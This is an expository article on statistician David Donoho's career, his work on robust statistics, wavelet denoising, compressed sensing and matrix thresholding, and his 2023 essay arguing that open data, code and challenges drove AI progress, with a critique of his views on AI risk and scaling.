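# David L. Donoho: career, statistical work and writing on AI

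## Education, career and honors

David Leigh Donoho (born 1957) is an American statistician at Stanford University, best known for his work on recovering signals and images from noisy or incomplete data. This work includes wavelet denoising, which removes noise from a signal, and compressed sensing, which rebuilds an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. More recently he has turned to artificial intelligence. In his essay "Data Science at the Singularity", he attributes the field's rapid progress to open data and code. He and his colleagues have also studied model collapse, the growing error in models trained on the output of earlier models.

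### Princeton and John Tukey

Donoho came to statistics through a part-time job. His father had told him to learn computer programming at college, and Princeton's employment office sent him to the statistics department, where he analyzed data on household energy use. He described those years in an August 2004 interview, available online in Imprints (2020), the newsletter of Singapore's Institute for Mathematical Sciences. A year after he started, the department acquired a minicomputer, one of the first outside Bell Labs to run Unix, and Don McNeil and Peter Bloomfield hired him to build its statistical software. The package, ISP, handled regression, graphics and data manipulation. By his account, hundreds of universities used it, especially after programmers at Berkeley revamped it as BLISS, until the languages S and R replaced it.

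ISP also included the basic tools of exploratory data analysis, which the Princeton statistician John Tukey set out in a book during Donoho's third year. An exploratory analyst plots and summarizes the data before choosing a model, looking for clusters, trends and odd values that a test chosen in advance would miss. Tukey supervised Donoho's undergraduate thesis and influenced his taste in problems. In a 2013 autobiography for the Shaw Prize, Donoho recalled Tukey's complaint that classical mathematical statistics was a search for "polished answers to yesterday's problems".

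The thesis belonged to robust statistics, the study of methods whose answers change little when some of the data are badly wrong. Its usual target is least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model. In a linear model each measured outcome y is a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ + noise

The analyst knows the inputs x and the outcomes y and wants the weights b. For any candidate weights, the residual is the gap between a measured outcome and the model's prediction. Least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. This is quick to compute and works very well when the noise follows a bell curve, but according to the prize essay in the Shaw Prize's *David L Donoho*, it is not optimal for many other kinds of noise, or for functions that are not smooth. Squaring causes much of the problem, because a residual ten times as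 large counts a hundred times as much, so the fit will change a lot to reduce one huge error.

The simplest linear model has a single unknown, a constant, and the least squares estimate of that constant is the mean. For 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the mean and the median are both 12. If a typing error turns the 14 into 1,000, the mean rises to 209.2, far from all five values, while the median stays at 12. The squared residuals around 12 now add up to 976,150, nearly all of it from the one bad number. Moving the estimate to 209.2 cuts the total to about 781,711 but fits the four good numbers very poorly. The median instead minimizes the sum of the absolute residuals, which is 992 for an estimate of 12 and 1,581.6 for 209.2. Tukey advocated the same switch from squares to absolute values for fitting equations.

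Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data whose replacement with arbitrary values can move the estimate any distance. A single bad value can ruin the mean of a sample of any size, while the median of five numbers withstands two bad values but not three. The breakdown point has a natural ceiling of one half, because bad data can be mistaken for good data once they are the majority.

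Many methods lie between the mean and the median. In an M-estimator, a "score function" sets how much each residual influences the estimate. In least squares, that influence grows in proportion to the residual, without limit, while the median gives every point equal influence regardless of distance. Tukey had proposed a score function called the biweight, which is r(1 − r²/c²)² for residuals r smaller than a cutoff c and zero beyond it, so that distant points have no influence. Donoho had programmed the biweight into ISP and wanted to know which score function was the right one.

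The Swiss statistician Peter Huber had provided a way to pose that question as a game against nature. The statistician picks the score function, nature then picks the most damaging contamination, and the best function is the one whose worst case is least bad. Donoho solved the game for contamination with a single peak. He told Imprints that, years later, Jim Berger came across an equivalent problem in Bayesian decision theory and published an equivalent solution.

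### Seismic data at Western Geophysical

After graduating summa cum laude in 1978, Donoho spent a year in Houston as a research geophysicist at Western Geophysical, an oil exploration company. The company made images of the subsurface from seismic recordings by fitting a linear model with thousands of unknowns to tens of thousands of observations. One image could take weeks on the largest mainframes then available, and the data were full of outliers. Donoho showed the geophysicists how to do robust regression, a senior researcher adopted it within days, and the images became much clearer. Western wanted to turn the method into a product immediately and sent him to London, where he presented the work to the chief geophysicist of the Saudi oil company Aramco. All of this comes from Donoho's own recollection, without before-and-after figures, though the company's eagerness to sell the method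 is some evidence that it worked.

His first scientific paper came out of the same job and dealt with blind deconvolution, the problem of sharpening a blurred signal without knowing what the blur was. His training in robust statistics helped unexpectedly. A blur mixes neighboring values together, and mixtures tend to look more like a bell curve than their ingredients do, so one can search for the filter whose output looks *least* like a bell curve. The departures from the bell curve that a robust statistician guards against were "gifts from heaven" here. Two other papers on the problem appeared at about the same time, one in astronomy and one in automatic control. About ten years later, engineers began to use such techniques heavily in digital communications.

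At Western Geophysical, Donoho was also puzzled that seismic researchers could solve problems with more unknowns than equations. Linear algebra alone cannot solve such problems, but the researchers succeeded because most of each underlying signal was zero. He spent much of his later career explaining their success.

### Harvard and Peter Huber

Donoho began his doctorate at Harvard in 1979, with Huber as his adviser. Huber was one of the three main founders of robust statistics and wrote its first systematic book, according to *David Leigh Donoho*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics archive. By then Huber had also adopted Tukey's view that statisticians should look at their data, and had acquired an expensive graphics computer for this, shared with Harvard's chemists. Donoho worked on both robust statistics and graphical data analysis.

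Donoho chose to work on robustness in many dimensions. With a single column of numbers, one can sort the values and distrust the extremes. Medical records that list blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and pulse have no such order, and a patient can look ordinary on each measurement even when the combination is very unusual. Taking the median of each column resists bad data, but the answer depends on the choice of axes, because the estimated center does not rotate with the data. Methods without this defect already existed, but Ricardo Maronna had shown that they could break down under fairly light contamination.

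Donoho's qualifying paper, a 70-page manuscript that Harvard accepted in April 1982, showed that an estimator could be both coordinate-free and resistant to heavy contamination. In *Donoho resume*, a CV from about 2001, he writes that the paper's estimators withstand contamination of up to 50% of the data. In the interview he put the figure at 49%, which is consistent because the guarantee holds for any share below half. Some of the estimators extend familiar one-dimensional methods, such as the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, and the W-estimate, a weighted average that gives outlying points less weight. Another was a new minimum-distance estimator. Werner Stahel did related work in Zürich at the same time. Donoho and Huber also wrote a joint paper on the breakdown point.

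Donoho's 418-page dissertation describes the design and implementation of DART, a compact programming language for data analysis, and its use in building systems for multivariate graphics. The background was the work on Huber's graphics computer, where Donoho and his fellow students displayed data as rotating clouds of points, whose motion gave a sense of depth. They filmed the results, and Donoho showed the films at conferences.

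Sources disagree on when Donoho received his PhD. The Shaw Prize and Princeton University's *Alumnus Donoho receives Shaw Prize in mathematics* (2013) give 1983, while the MacArthur Foundation's *David Donoho* (1991) and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Tiger of the Week* (2013) give 1984. His CV lists September 1983 for the acceptance of his dissertation and 1984 for the degree, which probably explains the difference.

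### Berkeley, Stanford and two companies

In 1983 Donoho went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral fellow at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute. There he met Lucien Birgé and Iain Johnstone, who had just joined the Stanford faculty and later became his most important co-author. Both worked on decision theory, which asks how well any procedure can do with a given amount of data. When Donoho joined Berkeley's statistics department as an assistant professor in 1984, some colleagues warned him not to let computing take up too much of his time, as it had for a faculty member who was revamping ISP. Another told him that tenure would take ten papers in the *Annals of Statistics*. He followed the advice and concentrated on theory, becoming an associate professor in 1987 and a full professor in 1990.

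Donoho also kept working on software. In 1985 he, Andrew Donoho and the statistician Miriam Gasko released MacSpin, a program that displayed data as rotating point clouds on the Apple Macintosh. It descended from PRIM-9, a system for viewing nine-dimensional data that Tukey had helped to develop for much larger computers. As a student, Donoho had seen a film of PRIM-9 and been thrilled by it. His company D2 Software produced MacSpin, and *MacUser* magazine named it the best scientific and engineering software of 1987.

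Sources disagree on when Donoho moved to Stanford. Princeton University gives 1990 and Princeton Alumni Weekly gives 1991. His CV lists him at Stanford from 1991, but also as a professor at Berkeley until 1997. A Stanford press report of June 1991, reproduced in MacTutor's *David Donoho Awards*, described him as a professor at both universities who had held the Stanford post "since September", meaning September 1990. This is the only one of these accounts written at the time, so 1990 is the likelier start, though it conflicts with his CV. Stanford named him to an endowed chair in 2002. He still held it in April 2026, when the department's profile page, Stanford University's *David Donoho*, listed him as Anne T. and Robert M. Bass Professor of Humanities and Sciences and Professor of Statistics.

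Donoho's second company, BigFix, did better commercially than his first. According to MacTutor, he and David Hindawi founded it in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, in April 1997, although his CV lists him as a consultant to it from 1996. BigFix first sold PC makers a tool that let users manage their own machines. In 2002 it moved to software for managing all the computers on a company's network, and customers at first used it mainly to install security patches. IBM bought BigFix in 2010 for about $400 million. Donoho has also served on the research staff of Renaissance Technologies, a quantitative hedge fund.

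### Honors

The MacArthur Foundation made Donoho a fellow in 1991, at age 34, with $225,000 over five years to spend as he liked. The foundation recognized his recovery of signals from very incomplete data, his theoretically optimal methods for estimating curves from noisy data, and his robust methods for contaminated high-dimensional data. It also noted that he made his software, including MacSpin, available to others. In 1994 he received the Presidents' Award of the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS), which then went to a statistician who would still be under 41 at the end of the year. COPSS's *Presidents' Award* has no individual citation for him, only the award's general purpose of honoring outstanding contributions to the profession. Johnstone won the award in 1995.

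The National Academy of Sciences elected Donoho to its applied mathematical sciences section in 1998. The election citation, reproduced in the academy's journal PNAS, covers theoretical and computational statistics, signal processing and harmonic analysis, and mentions both robust procedures and sparse data.

The Institute for Scientific Information named Donoho the most-cited author in mathematics for the 1990s. When Imprints asked him about a later ranking that also put him first, he played it down. He said that many of the papers were joint work with Johnstone, and that statisticians outrank mathematicians in such lists because scientists in every field use statistical tools, while few people outside mathematics can directly cite a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

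In 2010, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics jointly awarded Donoho the Norbert Wiener Prize for new mathematical tools in signal processing and image analysis, including compressed sensing. He won the $1 million Shaw Prize in 2013 for developing optimal algorithms for estimation in the presence of noise and efficient techniques for sparse representation and recovery in large data sets.

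Donoho received the Gauss Prize in 2018. The International Mathematical Union and the German Mathematical Union award it every four years, and the Institute of Mathematical Statistics describes it as the major prize in applied mathematics, for research with important applications outside the field. The International Mathematical Union's *Gauss Prize Citation* honors his contributions to the mathematical, statistical and computational analysis of signal processing, and cites shorter MRI scans as one result of compressed sensing. In 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) awarded him its Kilby Medal for "groundbreaking contributions to sparse signal recovery and compressed sensing", according to the citation quoted in Stanford University's *2022 IEEE Jack S. Kilby Signal Processing Medal for David Donoho*. He had first encountered the problem of sparse signal recovery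 in the oil business more than forty years earlier.

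## Sparse signals: wavelet denoising, compressed sensing and high-dimensional data

The seismic signals that had puzzled Donoho in Houston were sparse, meaning that a few large numbers describe the signal and the rest are zero or nearly zero. Most recordings do not look sparse at first. A photograph of a beach, for example, has hardly any zero pixels. But many signals become sparse when described differently, or "when viewed through the right lens", as Lu (2026) writes in the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*. Wavelets work well for giving sparse descriptions of images and many other signals.

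### Why wavelets make signals sparse

A wavelet is a short wave-like function, and sums of wavelets at different positions and scales can represent any signal. The oldest kind, the Haar wavelet, represents a signal by averages and differences. For example, the eight numbers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 10, 10, 10 are flat except for one jump. Grouped in pairs, they have averages 4, 4, 7, 10 and differences 0, 0, 6, 0. Pairing the averages gives new averages 4 and 8.5, with differences 0 and 3. Pairing once more gives the overall average, 6.25, and a difference of 4.5. The overall average and the seven differences are enough to rebuild the original list, and only four of these eight numbers are nonzero.

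The savings grow with the length of the list. A list of 1,024 numbers that is constant except for one jump can be stored as its average and at most ten nonzero differences, because the jump can fall inside only one pair at each of the ten scales. Smoother wavelets also give coefficients at or near zero on slopes and gentle curves. Most small patches of a photograph vary smoothly, so the large coefficients cluster around edges.

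Standard wavelet transforms rescale the differences so that independent noise of size σ in the data becomes independent noise of size σ in every coefficient. In the example with 1,024 numbers, the signal sits in at most 11 coefficients, while the noise is spread evenly over all 1,024.

### Denoising with Iain Johnstone

Donoho and Johnstone turned this difference into a method with three steps. The first takes the wavelet transform of the noisy data. The second applies soft thresholding, which sets small coefficients to zero and moves the others toward zero by a fixed amount t. The third transforms back. For a coefficient y, the middle step is:

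- y − t, if y is above t
- 0, if y is between −t and t
- y + t, if y is below −t

They set the threshold at t = σ√(2 ln n), where n is the number of coefficients. Coefficients smaller than t in absolute value become 0, and the rest move toward 0 by t. With n = 1,024 and σ = 1, the threshold is 3.72, so the coefficients 9, 4, 1.5 and −0.8 become 5.28, 0.28, 0 and 0. The threshold is this high because the largest of many noise values is much larger than a typical one. Among 1,024 independent noise values with σ = 1, there is about an 82% chance that none exceeds 3.72 in absolute value. In an account that MacTutor quotes, Donoho later compared a sparse signal to daisies sticking up above weeds, where the weeds are the noise.

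In practice σ is often unknown, so Donoho and Johnstone estimated it from the median size of the finest-scale coefficients. Most of these contain only noise, and the few that also contain signal act like outliers, which have little effect on a median.

To judge the method, they compared it with an ideal that no one can use in practice. Suppose an oracle revealed which true coefficients θᵢ are larger than the noise. One would keep those, at an expected squared error of σ² each, and set the others to zero, at an error of θᵢ² each. In *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage* (1994), Donoho and Johnstone proved that soft thresholding, without an oracle, satisfies:

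expected total squared error ≤ (2 ln n + 1) × (σ² + Σ min(θᵢ², σ²))

The error is at most a logarithmic factor times the sum of the ideal error and σ². For n = 1,024 the factor is 14.9. If σ = 1, 20 coefficients are large and the rest are zero, the ideal error is 20, the bound is 312, and leaving the data alone gives an error of 1,024. Most of the gap from the ideal comes from shrinking, because moving a large coefficient by 3.72 adds 3.72², or about 13.9, to its expected squared error. Donoho and Johnstone also showed that, for large n, no method without the oracle can improve on a factor of about 2 ln n in the worst case.

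The guarantee is still loose for many signals, and a lower threshold often does better when the signal's sparsity is roughly known. If a small fraction ε of the coefficients is nonzero, the threshold that minimizes the worst-case error is close to σ√(2 ln(1/ε)), according to *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010).

### Compressed sensing

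Denoising starts with a measurement of every entry. Compressed sensing tries to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, so that there are more unknowns than equations. The smallest example has two unknowns and one equation:

x₁ + 2x₂ = 2

Infinitely many pairs (x, y) satisfy x + 2y = 2. Least squares gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0.4, 0.8). It has no zeros, because one large number adds more to the sum of squares than two medium ones. L1 minimization gives the pair with the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8), 2 for (2, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), so the L1 solution is (0, 1), which is sparse.

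L1 minimization can still fail when there are too few measurements. If the true signal was (2, 0), it still returns (0, 1), and no other method could do better, since both pairs fit the one equation and have a single nonzero entry. Recovery needs enough measurements, and each must mix many entries together, because measuring entries one at a time would miss most of the nonzero ones. With suitably random mixtures, a signal with k nonzero entries out of N needs on the order of k log(N/k) measurements, which is far fewer than N when k is small.

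Donoho named the subject in "Compressed Sensing" (2006), which showed that L1 minimization can recover images from relatively few random measurements because wavelets make the images sparse. Emmanuel Candès, Donoho's former doctoral student, worked with Justin Romberg and Terence Tao and reached closely related results in parallel. The two lines of work deserve equal credit. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2006), Candès, Romberg and Tao reconstructed a standard medical test image exactly from a small part of its frequency data. They minimized the sum of absolute differences between neighboring pixels, a method closely related to L1 minimization. Candès and Tao also developed the restricted isometry property, a condition on the measurements under which every sufficiently sparse signal can be recovered, even with some noise.

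L1 methods are older than either group's work. They suited geophysics, where echoes from a few rock layers make a sparse signal. In 1973 Jon Claerbout and Francis Muir proposed using absolute values instead of squares for erratic seismic data, and in 1979 Howard Taylor, Stephen Banks and John McCoy used the L1 norm to recover sparse trains of seismic spikes. The later mathematics showed how many measurements such methods need.

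### The boundary between success and failure

"Of order k log(N/k)" leaves out the constant, which matters to anyone designing a scanner and which Donoho and Jared Tanner found. For large problems with random Gaussian measurements, L1 minimization switches abruptly from almost always succeeding to almost always failing when the number of nonzero entries passes a critical value. With N = 1,000 entries and n = 500 measurements, that value is about 193. With only 100 measurements it is about 19, so each nonzero entry requires about five measurements instead of 2.6.

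They derived the boundary using geometry. In three dimensions, the points whose coordinates have absolute values summing to at most 1 form an octahedron, and in N dimensions they form a similar body with many more faces. Taking n measurements projects this body into n dimensions, as a solid casts a flat shadow. Each pattern of nonzero positions and signs corresponds to one face, and L1 minimization recovers signals with that pattern exactly when the face is still a face of the projected body. The fraction of faces that survive is therefore the fraction of patterns that L1 minimization recovers, so the boundary concerns typical sparse signals. A guarantee for *every* sparse signal, such as the one from the restricted isometry property, is stronger but covers a much smaller range of problems, as Maleki and Donoho (2009) point out in *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed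 Sensing*.

The theorem covers Gaussian measurements, which real devices rarely make. In *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009), Donoho and Tanner therefore tested eight other kinds of matrix, including random selections of frequencies, which resemble what an MRI scanner measures. They solved 2,948,000 problems and found the boundary in nearly the same place for each kind of matrix. Statistical tests detected small differences from the Gaussian case, but these shrank as the problems grew. The match cannot hold for all matrices, since one filled with ones repeats the same measurement. According to *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity* (2024), later work confirmed their conjectures and suggested that the behavior is consistent across different types of random projections.

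The boundary also predicts how many bad observations a regression can tolerate, a question from robust statistics. Suppose that 1,000 observations follow a linear model with 500 unknown weights, and that the only noise is huge errors in some observations. The errors form a sparse signal with 1,000 entries. Eliminating the 500 unknown weights leaves 500 equations for that signal, so minimizing the sum of absolute residuals should recover the weights with up to about 193 bad observations. In Donoho and Tanner's simulations of such problems, the breakdown point closely followed the predicted curve.

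*Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) introduced a simpler algorithm, based on soft thresholding, that reaches the same boundary. It was designed to be faster than standard L1 solvers, which could take minutes or even hours on the largest problems. The algorithm starts with a guess of all zeros. In each round it uses the mismatch between the guess and the measurements to produce a noisy copy of the signal, then soft-thresholds that copy to get a better guess. The copy is noisy even when the measurements are perfect, because the signal's entries interfere with one another.

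If the current guess has a mean squared error of m, the next noisy copy has a noise variance of m × N/n. Halving the number of measurements doubles it. Thresholding then multiplies this variance by at most M(k/N), the lowest worst-case error that soft thresholding can guarantee in noise of variance 1 when k of the N entries are nonzero. The error is sure to shrink in every round if M(k/N) is smaller than n/N, and the boundary lies where the two are equal:

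M(k/N) = n/N

For k = 193 and N = 1,000, M is about 0.5, which gives the 500 measurements above. The algorithm needs one correction term that ordinary iterative thresholding lacks. Without it, the interference stops behaving like fresh noise after the first round, and the method fails well short of the boundary.

Real measurements are noisy too. If they add noise of variance σ², the error settles where m = M × (σ² + m × N/n), or:

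m = Mσ² / (1 − M × N/n)

The error thus stays proportional to the noise below the boundary and grows rapidly near it. Beyond the boundary, the worst-case error is unbounded. When Donoho and colleagues published this formula in 2010, they relied partly on simulations to support it, though a proof of the underlying error calculation for Gaussian matrices had just appeared.

### Faster MRI scans

An MRI scanner measures the strengths of different spatial frequencies in an image, and taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. Compressed sensing can fill in the missing measurements because medical images are sparse enough in wavelets. Michael Lustig, Donoho and John Pauly set out how to do this in *Sparse MRI* (2007). Shorter scans are particularly useful for children, as the MacArthur Foundation noted when it honored Candès in 2017 (quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, 2017).

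About 40 million scans were done each year in the United States, according to SLMath's *From Blackboard to Bedside* (2017), the briefing note for a talk Donoho gave to Congress. In 2017, General Electric and Siemens brought out scanners with an advertised tenfold speedup, according to Stanford University's *Leaping from blackboard to bedside* (2018), the notice for another of Donoho's talks. The International Mathematical Union's *Mathematics can inspire and help people think clearly* (2018) reported that the time for precision scans had fallen from 6 minutes to 25 seconds, and that Philips also used the technology.

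These figures are probably near the best case. They come from advertising and from reports on Donoho's lectures. MSRI's *Blackboard to bedside* (2017) reports that both General Electric and Siemens license his Stanford patents on compressed sensing. The speedup also depends on the type of scan. Scans of a moving heart contain more repetition to exploit than a single still image, and older methods had already shortened many routine scans. Still, three competing manufacturers adopted the technique, which is good evidence that it saves time in hospitals.

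Deep learning has since changed how scanners reconstruct images from incomplete data. Compressed sensing assumes that the image is sparse in wavelets or some similar description. A neural network learns from thousands of earlier scans what such images usually look like, which is much more specific. By 2025, General Electric, Siemens and Philips all sold deep-learning reconstruction, and the Philips version combined it with compressed sensing. Many of the networks keep the structure of iterative thresholding but replace the fixed wavelet transform and threshold with learned steps.

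The main loss with trained networks is theoretical, since hospitals have no boundary like Donoho and Tanner's for predicting when a network will fail. A network can also fill a gap with plausible anatomy that is not there. In 2020 Vegard Antun and colleagues showed that tiny changes to the measurements could cause serious errors in networks' images. But in 2021 Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues found that traditional sparsity methods were also vulnerable to such changes, so this weakness is not a clear reason to return to them.

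### Which patterns in a noisy matrix to keep

Sparsity also helps with data sets that have more variables than observations, such as thousands of gene measurements on a few hundred patients. Classical statistics assumed the reverse. In their survey *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the number of dimensions is rarely the real obstacle if the data have some simple structure. One such structure is sparsity, and another is low rank, which means that a few patterns account for a whole table of numbers.

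The singular value decomposition writes any table, or matrix, as a sum of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In a noisy matrix, the strong patterns tend to be signal and the weak ones noise, and the analyst must decide where to cut. Many analysts plot the singular values in order and look for a bend. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, replaced the bend with a number. For an n-by-n matrix with independent noise of size σ in each entry, they keep the singular values above

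(4/√3) × √n × σ ≈ 2.309 √n σ

and set the rest to zero. If σ is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value. Other constants apply to matrices that are not square.

The rule's cutoff is higher than the largest singular values that noise alone produces, which are about 2√n σ. For a 100-by-100 matrix with σ = 1, noise reaches about 20 and the cutoff is 23.1. A singular value of 22 almost certainly contains some signal, but noise has distorted the pattern that goes with it so badly that including that pattern does more harm than good.

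The exact cutoff is the observed strength at which keeping a pattern and dropping it give the same squared error. In a large matrix, a true pattern of strength x > 1, measured in units of √n σ, has an observed strength of x + 1/x. Dropping it gives a squared error of x², and keeping it gives 2 + 3/x². Just above x = 1, keeping it gives about five times as much error as dropping it. The two errors are equal when x² = 3, so the cutoff is √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3.

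In the worst case, this rule produces 3 units of squared error per true pattern. Keeping exactly the true number of patterns produces 5, even though it requires knowing that number. Soft thresholding of the singular values produces 6, though it does better than the rule when the signal is weak. The best possible way of shrinking singular values produces 2, so analysts who do not need a simple keep-or-drop rule can do better. Gavish and Donoho also noted that Patrick Perry's 2009 doctoral thesis had proposed an equivalent threshold.

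The rule assumes that the matrix is large, that true patterns are few, and that the noise is independent and equally strong everywhere. In simulations, the error formula worked reasonably well even for small matrices, but it became inaccurate for a 50-by-50 matrix with four true patterns because the patterns began to interact. The noise assumption is a more serious limitation. Errors are often correlated between neighboring sensors or between samples processed on the same day, and correlated noise can produce singular values above the cutoff, which the rule then keeps as signal.

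Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, developed a replacement for this case. The analyst supplies a generous upper limit on the number of true patterns. The method sets aside that many of the largest singular values, estimates the noise's behavior from the rest, and uses that estimate to calculate a cutoff. In one test with a 500-by-500 matrix, correlated noise and four true patterns, the method's cutoff kept only three, which gave the lowest possible error because the fourth was too weak to help. An analyst who wants to count the true patterns rather than reconstruct the matrix may therefore need a different tool.

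## Open research and the case against the "AI Singularity"

### From shared software to "50 Years of Data Science"

Jon Claerbout, the Stanford geophysicist who in 1973 had proposed using absolute values for seismic data, also influenced how Donoho published his work. In 1990 Claerbout set his research group the goal of letting anyone reproduce its results with the software on its CD-ROM. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) quotes Claerbout's recollection that some people thought the group were "braggarts, liars, or crazy".

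Donoho's group did the same for wavelets. Its free package, WaveLab, included the code and data behind the figures in the group's papers, so readers could rerun the methods without reprogramming them from a description. In a 1995 paper about the package, Jonathan Buckheit and Donoho restated Claerbout's principle that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the actual scholarship is the software and instructions that generated the figures. Lecturers still teach the passage, for example in the University of Washington course slides *Reproducibility*.

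By 2015 many universities were starting data science institutes and master's programs, often with little mention of statistics. Donoho responded with "50 Years of Data Science", a talk for the centenary of Tukey's birth that appeared as a paper in 2017. He argued that Tukey had called for such a field half a century earlier, and that it should cover all the work of learning from data, including cleaning the data and studying how analysts work in practice. He also drew attention to the competitions that he called the "secret sauce" of machine learning. Organizers publish a dataset and a prediction task, and a referee scores each team's entry on test data that the teams have not seen, so a program that has merely memorized the public examples will do badly.

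### Frictionless reproducibility

In "Data Science at the Singularity", which he released in October 2023 and *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2024, Donoho combined open code with competitive testing. He starts from something few people dispute: in the preceding decade, computers had become dramatically better at recognizing images, translating text, playing Go and predicting the structure of proteins. He attributes this to three practices that matured together:

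- **Shared data:** anyone can download the datasets that researchers use.
- **Re-executable code:** other researchers can rerun the complete workflow exactly.
- **Scored public challenges:** competitors work on the same task and dataset, and a public leaderboard ranks them by a numerical measure of performance.

Donoho calls the combination frictionless reproducibility. "Frictionless" means researchers get everything immediately and without asking permission, ideally with a single line of code. Under the older standard, researchers shared some code and data and described the rest in the paper, so anyone trying to repeat the work could get stuck on a step the paper left out.

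With all three practices in place, a researcher who hears of a better result can rerun it within minutes, change something and submit the new version for scoring. If the score improves, everyone can see by how much and build on the change. For example, in ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs, the winning error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won, to 3.6% in 2015.

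Fields with only two of the practices progress more slowly, according to Donoho, because something blocks the cycle:

| What the field has | What blocks it | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | No defined task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data and challenges | No access to competitors' code | The $1 million Netflix Prize |
| Code and challenges | No common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |

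The need for challenges is the least obvious. Donoho argues that a single number gives researchers a reason to care about reproducing each other's work and makes clear what each project has added. He came to this view against his inclinations. In 1983 he had gathered a dataset by hand for a challenge at a statistics conference, but a good entry then could simply be an interesting view of the data, which was closer to Tukey's idea of data analysis than a leaderboard is.

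Donoho's main example of how fast a tool can spread is Seurat, a software package for single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. When he first discussed it with a computational biologist, they were unsure whether they could trust it. A few meetings later, the biologist had been to a conference and told him that no one would take them seriously unless they presented their data with Seurat. Donoho studied several competing packages and concluded that Seurat had won because it was the easiest to pick up and made attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". The story is good evidence that convenient software spreads quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether the science improved. Donoho mentions no leaderboard on which Seurat beat its rivals.

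The "singularity" in the title comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who plotted the time between notable events in history and found it shrinking toward zero. Donoho applies this test to research and describes a "reproducibility singularity", in which the human effort needed to reproduce a computation and the time a field needs to adopt a new method are both falling to almost nothing.

Donoho's most contestable claim is that these practices, more than deep learning itself, produced the progress in AI. He argues that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, other methods would have improved in much the same way, given the same money and talent. He points out that contests in speech, face and fingerprint recognition had produced large gains decades earlier with other techniques. Those gains are evidence that contests help, but they do not show how much of the recent progress came from contests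 and how much from the "billions of compute dollars" that he says industry spent on deep learning.

Protein structure prediction is a harder case for Donoho's argument. By his account, the CASP contest had followed all three practices since the 1990s and brought gradual improvement. The big jump came when a company, DeepMind, entered with its AlphaFold system. Donoho attributes the win to overwhelming computational resources, but DeepMind trained the 2020 version in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a modest amount for a large AI project even then. AlphaFold's new design probably mattered more, which fits Donoho's emphasis on ideas. The system also learned from public data, but its design was developed inside a corporate lab.

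### Donoho's views on AI risk and scaling

Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, Donoho called "AI Singularity" "the wrong narrative for what's happening now". He thought outsiders saw a steady flow of innovations and wrongly inferred that some mysterious power had emerged inside the big laboratories. He accepted that progress was extraordinarily fast, but made no "dramatic claims of mass unemployment and human extinction".

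Donoho gives the fear of catastrophe much less attention than he gives research practice. He traces it to Kurzweil and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and objects that the supposed links from AI to "death and destruction" are vague. But he never says which link he has in mind, and more explicit versions of the argument existed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Donoho also says the worry is that AI will surpass people and then "be cruel to us", but most writers who make this argument worry instead about a capable system that pursues the wrong goal and is indifferent to people.

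Donoho blames the spread of the fear on social media influencers who "harvested clicks and likes", and on companies that welcomed the free publicity. Stories about all-powerful AI also helped the large labs, he argues, by suggesting that only they could build it. There was a lot of hype in 2023, but this account leaves out prominent researchers who warned about AI. Donoho mentions an open letter calling for a pause in AI research and cites a *Guardian* article of May 30, 2023. That article was actually about a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning.

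Donoho's case against scaling is mostly about money. He calls improving models mainly by adding data and computation "brutal scaling" and says it has a "breathtakingly bad exchange rate". In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. At that rate, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Donoho concluded that training costs could not grow by another factor of 100 or 1,000, as they had in the previous decade. He noted that data centers already used a noticeable share of the world's energy, and he expected aging societies to want to spend their savings on medicine and nursing.

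The loss does fall slowly, but it is a poor guide to a model's value. A small reduction can turn a program that usually fails at a task into one that usually succeeds, and customers may pay a lot for that.

Donoho was also answering Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using ever more computation beat methods built on human insight. Donoho's counterexample is the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from the 1960s that splits a signal of n data points into frequencies in about n log n steps instead of n². For a million data points, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold reduction. He argues that ideas like this one created the products that paid for faster chips.

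Finally, Donoho considers whether AI could improve itself. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Donoho agrees that open workflows allow some automatic improvement. A program can take a published method, add steps before or after it, try many settings and keep whatever scores best. He accepts that this could make performance in a field rise sharply, but he expects only "incremental bumps to performance", which would quickly use up the value of "each human-supplied idea". He assumes that the ideas will keep coming from people.

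### Replies to the essay

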